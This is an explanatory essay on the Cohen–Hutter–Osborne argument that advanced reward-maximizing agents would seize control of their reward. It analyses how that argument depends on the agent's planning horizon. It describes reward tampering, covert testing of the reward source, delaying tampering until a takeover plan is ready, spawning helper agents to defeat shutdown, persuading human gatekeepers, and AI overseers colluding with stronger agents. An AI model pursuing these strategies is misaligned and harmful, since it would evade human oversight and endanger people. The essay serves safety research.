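# Does the argument that advanced agents will seize control of their reward depend on long horizons?

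## What is a reward-maximizing agent, and what is its horizon?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns from numbers, called rewards, that it receives as it acts. Designers choose the reward so that it rises when the agent does what they want, and they build or train the agent to make the total large. In 2022 the researchers Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this sort would take control of whatever delivers its reward, with fatal results for people. This argument may depend on the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future it counts rewards when choosing an action. An agent that counts only its next few rewards would seem to have far less to gain from taking control than one that counts the rewards of the next million years.

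### The loop of action, observation and reward

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), an agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a reward. The agent may use its whole history of actions, observations and rewards to choose the next action. Its policy is the rule that maps this history to an action.

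*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the loop with a small board game in which an agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent receives this number, which goes up when diamonds reach the goal area, but no instruction to fetch them.

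Some agents start out with a model of their environment, that is, a way to compute what each action will lead to. A chess program has the rules of chess. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen prefers the name "optimal control" for this case, and says that reinforcement learning in its full generality involves an agent that has to learn the effects of its actions. (Chess and Go are not perfectly clean examples, as Cohen admits, because the rules do not tell the program what its opponent will play.)

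Knowing the environment makes a large difference. Hutter points out that if the environment is known and deterministic and the agent's lifetime is finite, one can in principle find the best policy by checking every possible behavior in advance, which makes the problem trivial. Without a model of the environment, even a perfect reasoner can fail. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, choosing 1 as the first action brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and choosing 0 brings no reward ever. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that knows which world it is in gets all the available reward, but one that doesn't know has to guess, and no policy does well in both worlds.

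Nobody has a program that simulates the real world, so an agent that acts there must learn from experience. It doesn't have to learn an explicit model of the world. Kim and Lee (2026) observe in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that most practical reinforcement learning uses experience to estimate directly which actions lead to reward. But an agent that does model the world must include in its model an account of where its reward comes from, and the 2022 argument begins with this requirement.

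### Three ways to add up reward

To compare policies, we assign each one a number, its value, which is the expected sum of the rewards that follow from it. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Three versions of this sum matter here, and they differ greatly in how much distant rewards count.

If the agent will run for a known number of steps, m, the simplest course is to count every reward equally:

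V = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

Hutter first defines the best agent this way, with m as its lifetime. At step k, only the rewards from rₖ to rₘ remain, so the horizon shrinks as k approaches m.

With no known end, a plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the sum of rewards finite and puts more weight on early rewards, so that agents tend to reach their goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy also interprets discounting by γ as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

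The remaining version divides the agent's life into episodes, bounded stretches of interaction whose rewards the designer sums separately. For an agent at step j of episode i, with the steps of each episode numbered from 0 to m − 1, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, write in effect:

V = E[r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)]

This formula is almost the same as the fixed-lifetime sum, but the agent continues after the episode ends. It then receives rewards in episode i + 1, which it gave no weight when choosing its actions in episode i.

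Suppose a reward of 1 lies 200 steps ahead. An agent with 1,000 steps left and no discounting counts it in full. An agent with γ = 0.99 counts it as 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. An agent whose episode ends in 50 steps counts it as zero, and would do the same for a reward of a million, because the end of an episode removes later rewards from the sum entirely, whereas discounting only shrinks them.

A discounting agent gives some weight to every future step, but most of the weight falls within a limited span, called the agent's effective horizon. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is also a rough measure of this span in steps. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 1/0.01, or 100 steps.

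The measure is rough. After H steps, the share of the total weight still to come is γ^H. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, that share is about 0.37, so the first 100 steps hold about 63 percent of the weight. The first 69 steps hold half of it, and the first 459 hold 99 percent. Theorists who need precision fix a tolerance first. Kim and Lee define the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share is no larger than the tolerance. By that definition, a horizon of 100 steps corresponds to a tolerance of a little over a third, which is large.

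How far ahead an agent looks in real time depends on the length of each step as well as the discount factor γ. In an example of Murphy's, each step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. With one step a day, γ = 0.99 would give a horizon of 100 days.

At the lowest value, γ = 0, the sum includes only the next reward. An agent that maximizes this sum is called myopic, as are agents that act for the next few rewards. Cohen suggested on the Hear This Idea podcast that one could regard ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce correct labels, as a very myopic case of reinforcement learning, where the program gets a reward for a correct guess and no later rewards count.

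### AIXI, the idealized agent

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that has unlimited computing power and must learn its environment from scratch. At each step it considers every computer program that could be its environment and discards those that would have produced a different history from the one it has seen. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every additional bit of program length, so simpler environments count for more. For each possible policy, AIXI uses these weights to average the total reward the policy would earn across the remaining environments, and it takes the first action of the policy with the highest average. It repeats the calculation after each new observation and reward. The designer has to choose how many future steps the total covers, a choice that Hutter calls the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

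No computer can run AIXI. No other agent earns more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but other agents can earn more in particular environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. AIXI's long-run guarantees also depend on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights under which AIXI starts with a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. With this prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

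Cohen and colleagues defend using AIXI to reason about very capable machines. They argue that "future AI" is an informal concept that nobody can evaluate formally, and that all design and analysis would be hand-waving until a well-defined algorithm takes its place. AIXI is such an algorithm, and lack of ability cannot explain anything it does wrong, so if it neglects its task, the fault must lie in its goal or its prior. But AIXI maximizes expected reward by definition. A conclusion about AIXI therefore applies to a trained system only to the extent that training has produced something that also plans for reward, which needs separate evidence.

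### Horizon, memory and the length of tasks

"Short-term" and "long-term" can refer to several properties of an agent that can vary independently. An agent's horizon determines only which future rewards count toward the sum it maximizes, not how much past experience it learns from. For example, Cohen and colleagues propose a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which starts each episode by picking the most probable model of the world given its entire history. When it is not exploring, it then acts to maximize only the current episode's reward. Its horizon ends with that episode, however many earlier episodes it has learned from.

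An agent with a short horizon might still predict next year's events very well, even though none of the reward it maximizes depends on them. A long horizon also doesn't require a long memory, since an agent that remembers only its last observation could have a discount factor close to 1.

The length of the agent's tasks is also distinct from its effective horizon. If a task takes 1,000 steps and the effective horizon is 10, the agent will tend to neglect actions whose rewards come much later. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a larger one. Designers therefore have a commercial reason to lengthen horizons, whatever the effect on safety.

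An agent can also have a long horizon when each of its tasks is short. An agent that takes ten steps to sort each parcel and has a discount factor of 0.9999 makes each choice with a horizon of about 10,000 steps, or a thousand parcels. Dividing work into small tasks doesn't shorten the horizon unless the designer also stops the sum of rewards at the end of each task, and a designer could instead put a thousand small tasks into one long episode.

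### Tampering with the reward process and securing it

The reward process is the physical system that produces an agent's reward. In a simulation, it is the code that computes the reward. In the real world, it also includes sensors, wires and human evaluators. Everitt and colleagues list its typical parts as an implemented reward function, a mechanism that collects data for that function, and sometimes a channel through which users can update it.

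Reward tampering is any action that changes the reward by acting on the reward process instead of doing the task. It differs from exploiting a loophole in the reward rule. Suppose the designers of the diamond game had rewarded the agent each time a diamond entered the goal area. An agent that repeatedly pushed one diamond in and out would be exploiting a loophole, because the reward process would still be working as designed. An agent that rewrote the code that counts the diamonds would be tampering. Software bugs can make tampering possible. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could perhaps use it to set the score directly.

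On Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. If the agent tampers with this process by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, its reward is 1, whatever the box displays. Tampering this way takes only a moment and yields reward immediately, but the reward probably won't last, because somebody will notice and turn the agent off.

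Securing the reward process means taking lasting control of it, including of anyone who could interrupt it. Cohen says the best way for the agent with the paper to do this would be to take over the world, if possible, and use all available resources to make sure that nothing ever interferes with the number the camera records. When asked whether sealing off the room would be enough, Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its maximal reward at some point in the next million years, and another precaution would cut this to one in ten million. On Cohen's account, the agent takes the precaution because its goal gives it no reason to stop. Cohen and colleagues had earlier called this kind of takeover "reward hijacking".

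An agent can tamper with its reward without securing it. Everitt and colleagues recount a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their brains, and they kept pressing until they forgot to eat and sleep. If the stimulation counts as reward, the rats tampered with it but did nothing to protect the supply, even though they could not keep pressing for long without food.

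In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an idealized agent modeled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs. They argued that a reward-maximizing agent would use the box to feed itself the maximum reward. When they also allowed the environment to alter the agent's code, they found that, under simplifying conditions, the optimal agent behaved exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

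Putting the paper in front of the camera yields reward at the next step. A defense against comets takes effort now, and its only possible benefit is to preserve rewards that would otherwise have stopped centuries later. An agent whose sum of rewards ends before then gains nothing by building one.

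## Why would a capable agent take control of its own reward?

An agent that values distant rewards has a reason to protect their source. It might protect either the reward process or the good results that its designers meant to reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable agent would run an experiment to find out which of the two its reward depends on. According to the paper, the experiment can only show that reward depends on the signal, so the agent would then secure the reward process.

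The argument concerns "sufficiently advanced" agents. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen explains that this means agents capable enough to take over the world if they wanted to. He doesn't expect AI of human ability to threaten everyone's survival, except by helping to build something more advanced, and he doesn't say when dangerous agents will arrive. The conclusion rests on six assumptions, four about how the agent learns what its reward depends on and two about whether it could win a conflict with people.

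### The magic box and two models of reward

Cohen's box displays a number that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the number, and a program reads the image and passes the number to the agent. The box is magic in that it is never wrong. Real evaluators make mistakes, and a clever agent could fool them, but these problems are left out of the example to test whether any danger remains without them. The agent must learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

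Cohen says on Hear This Idea that for an agent to follow the instruction "make the world better", somebody would have to turn that sentence into a program that selects actions in the intended way. He has seen no convincing proposal for doing this, though he doesn't call it impossible.

After some time the agent has a long record of rewards, and at least two models explain it. In the distal model, the reward equals the number that the box displays, while in the proximal model it equals the number that the camera sees. ("Distal" and "proximal" refer to the distance from the agent's own computation.) As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have been the same, so both models fit every past reward. More rewards of the same kind would not help the agent choose between them. Other models fit as well, such as one in which the reward equals the number traveling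 down a wire after the program has read the image.

The difference matters once the agent plans. If it were certain of the distal model, it would try to raise the number on the box, which by construction means making the world better. Cohen grants that it might still seek power to make sure things went well. Under the proximal model, the state of the world matters only insofar as it affects what the camera records.

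The same two models arise with any other source of reward, because reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a human smile. The agent could glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. Cohen therefore dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. In the magic box example, the designers' choice of what to reward needs no correction.

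### What the agent must be like

The first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do. Cohen gives the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. To do better than a human therapist, it would almost certainly have to be at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. He also imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To score well, it must use its early attempts at each game to work out what earns points. If people can think of the proximal model, an agent this good at forming hypotheses should think of it too. Some critics deny that a trained agent would be trying to get reward at all, and their objection applies most directly to this assumption.

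An agent that considers both models still needs a reason to find out which is right. The second assumption is that it understands what it could gain and lose by learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 1 percent. If that model is right, the agent could raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 by controlling what the camera sees, a gain of 0.4 per step. If it could keep this up for a million steps, its expected gain would be 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4,000, while a test that used up one step would sacrifice at most 1 unit of reward. Cohen says, however, that an agent should not bother with a test if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about the next five rewards.

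Cohen makes this assumption because he thinks an agent can hardly act with great competence if it chooses badly what to learn. He states it as an assumption because he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

The third assumption is that the agent doesn't start with a large bias against the proximal model, though it doesn't have to prefer that model. Such a bias could come from favoring simpler models. Under AIXI's weighting, a model that took 20 more bits to describe than its rival would start with about a millionth of the rival's weight. Cohen argues that the difference in description length should be small for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent already has to represent computers, cameras and people in detail to do its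 job, and it can use those representations to describe the proximal model in few extra bits. He adds that an agent that ruled out the proximal model in advance would probably rule out many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less capable.

### Chess, where the argument fails

Cohen thinks the assumption about bias is false for a chess program. If an agent has only ever observed chess boards, the simplest explanation of its reward is that it comes from winning at chess. The proximal alternative has to describe planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell in that computer that records who has won. This explanation is far more complex, and a rational agent would spend no time on it. It would also be hard to test, since the agent's only actions are chess moves. However well the agent plays, it is safe in this respect because it is so strongly biased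 toward the distal model.

Agents confined to small artificial worlds can do useful work. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He doubts that this confinement will protect us for long. People had to notice that these problems were worth solving, and an AI strong enough to be dangerous could pick such problems better than people can. Its operators would then have little reason to keep it in an artificial world. Cohen also expects developers to build advanced agents on top of ready-made models of the real world. These are forecasts about what developers will find convenient, so they give weaker support than the point about complexity. A developer who accepted the inconvenience could still rely on the exception.

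Perhaps designers could create the bias on purpose. An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. But the designers need a way to tell it, such as a button they press whenever a reward is invalid. The agent can then adopt a revised proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which again fits all the data. This makes the proximal model a little more complex and leaves the distal model unchanged. Cohen thinks that enough such measures might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like to see research on this.

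### The test

The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the two models without giving up much. Cohen points out that this fails only if every test a very capable agent could try would require a large sacrifice. He argues that anyone who claims this about a particular setting needs to prove it, and that designers are unlikely to foresee and block every method. A short horizon makes testing a bigger sacrifice, because even a brief experiment takes up much of the time the agent cares about.

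In the magic box example, the agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the reward process has always used the camera's image. This contradicts the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box. If that model allows for no exceptions, this one result is enough to reject it, even if the agent had given it a probability of 99 percent.

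The agent might keep a patched model, in which reward equals the number on the box except when something blocks the camera's view. This doesn't help the designers, because to fit the result, the patched model must also predict a reward of 1 whenever the agent holds up a 1. An agent that maximizes predicted reward therefore has the same reason to hold it up.

No experiment of this kind can favor the distal model, since whenever the two numbers differ, the reward matches the one the camera sees. The abstract of the 2022 article describes the problem more generally. Designers send a large reward as a message that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that."

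An agent that runs the test risks people noticing and switching it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen co-authored, explains that an AI that expected people to shut it down if they discovered its tampering would wait to tamper in earnest until it had a workable plan for taking over. A test can be much smaller than a takeover, because a difference between the two numbers that lasts a single step gives the agent the evidence it needs. The fourth assumption is therefore most doubtful where operators would notice even a discrepancy this brief.

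### From the test to a takeover

The agent now chooses its actions to maximize the number that the camera sees. The sheet of paper in front of the camera already gives it the highest possible reward, so it only has to make sure that reward continues. Besides comets, Cohen and Hutter mention cosmic rays and meddling humans as dangers in a 2022 article for The Conversation, and say that the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk.

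A small calculation shows why it would not stop. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step until something ends the supply for good, and that this happens with probability q at each step. Over T steps, its expected total is

(1 − (1 − q)^T) / q

For a million steps, this comes to about 632,000 if q is one in a million, 952,000 if q is one in ten million, and 995,000 if q is one in a hundred million. Each tenfold reduction in q adds less to the total than the last, but always adds something, and the sum contains no term for the energy the agent uses. People need some of that energy to grow food. On this account, people die because the agent takes what they live on and removes anyone who might interfere, not because it wants to harm them.

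The step from "more protection always helps" to "the agent uses everything" needs some care. Cohen grants that an agent almost certain of its future reward would be wary of doing things that have never been done, such as taking its own computer apart, in case something went wrong. The same caution would apply to untried defenses, but not to adding more of a defense that had already proved reliable.

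An agent that altered its own code so that the memory cell holding its reward always read 1 would still have to stop people from changing it back. When an interviewer asked why an agent would not just make this change, Cohen replied that no plausible model of the world predicts lasting reward from it alone, since people could shut the computer down the next day. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records evidence from Cohen and Osborne, in which Cohen compared an agent taking control of its reward to an animal in training. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer needs to do tricks, and a bear that you try to train in the woods with a bag of treats would probably take the bag.

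The argument also requires that a takeover be possible. The fifth assumption is that if nobody can conceivably find a theoretical argument ruling out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably bring it about. Even an agent that can only produce text may have such a range, because people act on what they read. Cohen cites a 2002 role-playing experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade three people, who played its operators, to give it wider powers. All three had believed that nothing could persuade them, but two gave in. Three games between people are slight evidence about superhuman machines, but they suggest that a human gatekeeper is a weak barrier.

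An agent in this position would also plan for people trying to switch it off. Cohen suggests that it might get somebody to run a program that creates a helper agent, whose task is to gain power and protect the original agent's reward. Switching off the original would then achieve nothing. If the agent planned well, people would see no sign of trouble until they could no longer stop it, so the absence of warning signs would be little evidence that they were safe.

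The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a game that can be won. Here the opponent is humanity, and the game is the contest over energy and infrastructure. Cohen says this assumption amounts to saying that his notion of dangerous AI makes sense. He defines a sufficiently advanced agent as one that could take over the world, so an agent that couldn't is not a counterexample to the argument. The argument doesn't establish whether anyone will ever build an agent this capable.

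Cohen gave a shorter version of the argument in an interview, Center for AI Policy's *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). He said that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximizing reward, and that truly maximizing expected reward requires eliminating threats to it. He called this version not quite careful enough but basically correct. It leaves out why an agent with a perfectly accurate source of reward would protect the camera and neglect the box, which the two models and the test explain.

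### Why other agents would not stop it

Several research programs have explored using other AI systems to restrain a dangerous advanced agent. In scalable oversight, for example, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in a chain, with people supervising the weakest. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this is not a good way to keep control of reinforcement learners, because a more powerful agent can always offer the overseers more than people can.

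He argues that an overseer no more capable than people would make little difference. One that is much more capable, and that also plans for long-term reward, would take control of its own reward process if it could. A still stronger agent could tell this overseer that a certain program will take over the world and give them both maximal reward forever, as long as the overseer keeps quiet. The agents don't need an elaborate conspiracy, because one does all the work and the others let it happen. Adding more layers of overseers doesn't help if they are all agents of this kind.

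The offer is attractive only if the overseer expects the stronger agent to keep its promise after winning. Cohen's discussion of two equally capable agents suggests why the stronger agent might do so. Most of what protects one agent's reward process, such as a system that deflects comets, also protects the other's, so the two have little to fight over. Each would lose far more by risking a fight than by sharing, and neither would gain anything by including people in the arrangement.

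Designers could instead give two agents opposite goals, so that each gains by thwarting the other. In a proposal called AI safety via debate, two systems argue for different answers and a human judge rewards the winner. Cohen thinks this balance is unstable. If the judge stops trusting one debater, that debater can no longer warn the judge about its opponent, and the opponent can then persuade the judge to run a harmful program. He compares relying on this balance to expecting a basketball game to stay scoreless because each team has an opponent.

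The balance would also have to hold every time. Cohen prefers a method with a 20 percent chance of being safe on all its runs to one with an independent 80 percent chance of being safe on each run. After ten runs, the chance that the second method has never failed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and it keeps falling with each further run.

The multi-agent argument applies only to overseers that maximize long-term reward. Cohen makes an exception for a chain of programs that imitate people, which he thinks would behave much like a human organization.

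### The ways out that the authors name

The abstract of the 2022 article lists five approaches that might avoid the problem, and says that the authors have concerns about them. Cohen's interviews and essay indicate how each would work:

- Myopia: a myopic agent has less reason to pay for the test or to prepare a takeover.
- Imitation learning: a program that predicts what a person would do, and then does it, should take over the world only if the person would.
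- Quantilization: the agent imitates a person on a good day, for example by choosing as the person would in the best tenth of cases, so that it never does anything wholly unlike a human action.
- Risk aversion: the agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, which makes radically new plans look bad, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad.
- Inverse reinforcement learning: the agent receives no reward, and instead works out people's goals from their behavior.

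Cohen would most like developers to adopt imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would threaten humanity. Imitation offers no obvious way to do much better than the people being copied, so quantilization appeals to those who want better performance.

Uncertainty weakens quantilization. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do, so it gives a small probability, say one in a million, to many actions that no person would take. If the agent then selects the best one-in-a-trillion outcome, it can choose any of these actions, and in effect it is maximizing reward again. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines a related method that developers use on language models, which penalizes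 a system for straying too far from an imitative policy. The paper shows that this method can fail when the imitative policy comes from a Bayesian predictor, which spreads probability over many hypotheses.

A form of the original ambiguity also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent observes recorded human actions and must infer what the people were trying to do. It could infer that they were trying to bring about good results, or that they were trying to get human-like actions entered into the machine, since every recorded action also had that effect. An agent that adopted the second explanation, the proximal model, would want to control the machine's records. Cohen thinks it somewhat more plausible in this case that an agent would dismiss the proximal model from the start.

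In his essay, Cohen adds a possibility that he had overlooked in 2022. Suppose an agent stops seeing its rewards at some point, knows this, and tries to maximize the rewards it would have received. No test can distinguish the two models, because the agent will never see a result. It has to give weight to both, and a very capable agent would try to satisfy both at once. In the magic box case, it would hold a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. People might do well in such a world, but the agent could no longer correct its understanding of its goal, and Cohen expects few developers to give up continued learning without a good reason.

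### How likely Cohen thinks the assumptions are to fail

Cohen's essay estimates how likely it is that the argument doesn't apply to the agents people actually build. An assumption can hold for some agents and fail for others, so for each assumption he estimates the probability that it fails for at least a certain share of agents.

| Assumption | Fails for at least this share of agents | Cohen's credence |
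|---|---|---|
| Human-level hypothesis generation | 5% | 10% |
| Rational weighing of the value of learning | 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| No large bias against the proximal model | 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| Cheap test between the models | 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| Rich range of actions makes takeover possible | 10% | 15% |
| Capable agent beats weaker opponents | 1% | 5% |

For example, Cohen gives a probability of 25 percent to the claim that at least 35 percent of these agents would be heavily biased against the proximal model. All his figures are deliberately optimistic. He is prepared to defend them against someone more hopeful, and he warns readers not to assume that they are close to his real credences.

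A single agent that satisfies all six assumptions could be enough for a catastrophe, so the table doesn't show the chance that humanity escapes. Cohen estimates a 10 percent chance that every agent violates at least one assumption. This would take a good deal of luck. If the assumptions about learning, bias and the test failed for 40, 35 and 30 percent of agents, the failures could cover every agent only if they hardly overlapped, because these shares add up to just 105 percent.

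Cohen then adds this 10 percent to the other routes to survival: 20 percent for laws that governments successfully enforce, 28 percent for a smaller group that stops everyone else, and 3 percent for a world in which hardly anyone is careless. The total is 61 percent, which leaves at least 39 percent for catastrophe. Adding the figures treats the routes as never overlapping, which gives the highest chance of survival these numbers allow. But the result is only as reliable as the individual judgments, and he derives none of them from data.

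The credences in the table are also conditional. Cohen supposes that at least ten people, companies or AIs run extremely capable agents that plan over the long term. He also supposes that these operators are not content with imitations of humans, and that they either believe almost any design is safe or make no deliberate effort to avoid the six assumptions. His 30 percent estimate for an expensive test therefore applies to agents with long horizons, and he gives no corresponding figure for myopic ones.

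## Which steps of the argument need a long horizon?

Cohen usually presents the conclusion as one about agents that plan far ahead. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he uses "dangerous AI" only for very capable agents that plan over the long term, use a learned model of the real world, and satisfy all six assumptions. *Michael Cohen*, a profile on the website of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, also ties his result to algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term". Yet none of the six assumptions, as he words them, mentions a length of time. The horizon matters when the agent works out whether a test is worth running, whether a takeover would finish soon enough to be worthwhile, and how much protection its reward needs. It matters much less for how the agent forms hypotheses or how well it would do in a conflict with people.

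### Forming hypotheses about reward

A good explanation of past rewards is useful at any horizon. Cohen illustrates the first assumption, about forming hypotheses, with an agent that talks with a depressed patient. Even if this agent chose each reply only for the reward that immediately follows, a correct guess about the cause of the depression would help it choose, and it could use every earlier conversation to make that guess. The distal and proximal models both explain past rewards, so a myopic agent could think of either.

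Experimentation depends more on the horizon. In Cohen's video game example, the agent gets 50 attempts at each game. Experimenting in the first few loses points that the agent makes up for in later attempts, so an agent that counted only the current attempt would have less reason to experiment.

Cohen relies on cases like this when he answers critics who doubt that an advanced agent would think about the origin of its reward. His essay describes a task in which an agent must observe reward in the short term to learn how to optimize it over the long term. He argues that only an agent that considers different models of where reward comes from could do well at this task. That seems right for tasks in which learning now increases later reward. The video games require a horizon of perhaps 50 attempts, which is far shorter than a million years but longer than one step.

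The third assumption, that the agent has no large bias against the proximal model, concerns the weights it initially gives its models, which don't depend on the horizon. AIXI, for example, weights programs by their length alone, whatever its horizon. But the horizon does affect how large a bias must be before the agent can reasonably ignore the proximal model.

### When a test repays its cost

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent has N steps left and counts all their rewards equally. It gives probability p to the proximal model, and a test that costs c units of reward would settle the question. If the proximal model turns out to be right, the agent prepares for T steps, losing no reward in the meantime, and then takes control of the signal. From then on it earns g more per step than it would have otherwise. If the distal model is right, the agent goes back to work and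 has lost c. On average, the test pays when

p × g × (N − T) > c

or, rearranged, when

N > T + c/(pg)

Let p = 0.1, g = 0.2, c = 0.5 and T = 100. Then c/(pg) = 25, so the agent expects a net gain from the test if it has more than 125 steps left. With N = 1,000, the expected gain is 0.02 × 900 = 18, or 17.5 after subtracting c. With N = 5, the horizon ends 95 steps before the preparation does, so the agent would lose 0.5 and gain nothing.

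The agent could skip the test and act on a guess. But if the distal model is right, working on the camera and neglecting the box loses reward. With p = 0.1, the agent would gain 0.2 with probability 0.1 and suffer this loss with probability 0.9, so the guess has a negative expected value once the loss exceeds about 0.022 per step.

Cohen has said that a short horizon undermines this part of the argument. On Hear This Idea, an interviewer asked whether the argument made sense only for agents that care about the sum of their rewards over all time. Cohen answered that an agent maximizing its average reward would behave in much the same way. (In the illustration, the average gain per step is 0.0175 for N = 1,000 and approaches 0.02 as N grows, because the preparation and the test affect the average less.) But he made an exception for agents that consider only the next five rewards or that discount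 severely. For them, experiments take up a larger fraction of the time they care about, so the fourth assumption, that a test sacrifices little reward, would fail. He agreed that whether this behavior is optimal "depends on it having fairly long time horizons".

He repeats the point in the essay, writing that myopia casts "serious doubt" on the fourth assumption. A one-step test takes up a fifth of a five-step horizon but only a thousandth of a 1,000-step one. He also claims to refute all the main safety proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind, except those that amount to myopic agents or keep an agent very close to imitating people. He concedes that a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning may not be particularly dangerous if it is myopic and receives its reward immediately.

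The stronger the agent's bias against the proximal model, the longer the horizon needed to make testing it worthwhile. If the proximal model takes 20 more bits to describe than the distal model, p is about one in a million, and the threshold rises from 125 steps to about 2.6 million. An agent with 1,000 steps left would then be right to ignore the proximal model, while one with ten million steps left should test it. With a difference of 100 bits, the threshold would be about 3 × 10³⁰ steps, so a chess program with a strong enough bias is safe in this respect at any realistic horizon. Cohen's example of a test not worth making combines odds of a billion to one with a horizon of five rewards, so it doesn't separate the effect of bias from the effect of a short horizon.

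Some of the losses a test can cause grow with the horizon, so a longer horizon doesn't make every test worthwhile. Suppose the agent currently gets a reward of 0.8 per step, and its operators might notice the test and switch the agent off for good. It would then lose 0.8 for every remaining step. With the other numbers unchanged, even an agent with an extremely long horizon should run the test only if the chance of being switched off is below about one in 40. The argument therefore requires a test that people are unlikely to notice and that gives up little reward.

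### An agent that needs no test

An agent might already be sure of the proximal model, perhaps because an insect once landed on the lens and the reward followed the camera's image, or because the agent has read how its reward reaches it. It then has no reason to give up reward to test the model, and a takeover increases its expected reward whenever N is greater than T. The table shows the expected net gain in reward with the same numbers as before.

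| Steps left | Uncertain agent that pays for a test | Agent certain of the proximal model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 125 | 0 | 5 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 180 |

Certainty lowers the threshold only from 125 steps to 100, because most of the delay comes from the preparation. It also means the agent gives up no reward to experiment, and that sacrifice is where Cohen says myopia breaks the argument. An agent with five steps left still gains nothing from a takeover that needs 100, but now only because the takeover is too slow.

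In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors restate the argument so that the agent doesn't need to run a test. They imagine an agent that understands reinforcement learning and knows how its own computer implements it. It works out that each of its past successes put a high value into a certain memory location, and concludes that controlling this location is all it needs for perfect performance on every future task. It has to reach this conclusion by reasoning, because it presumably had no chance to tamper during training, when people were watching closely.

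This version requires the agent to understand more than the 2022 version does. Knowledge of the training code can justify the conclusion, because the code determines what happens when the number in memory differs from what people intended. Past rewards alone can't, since they fit both models equally well.

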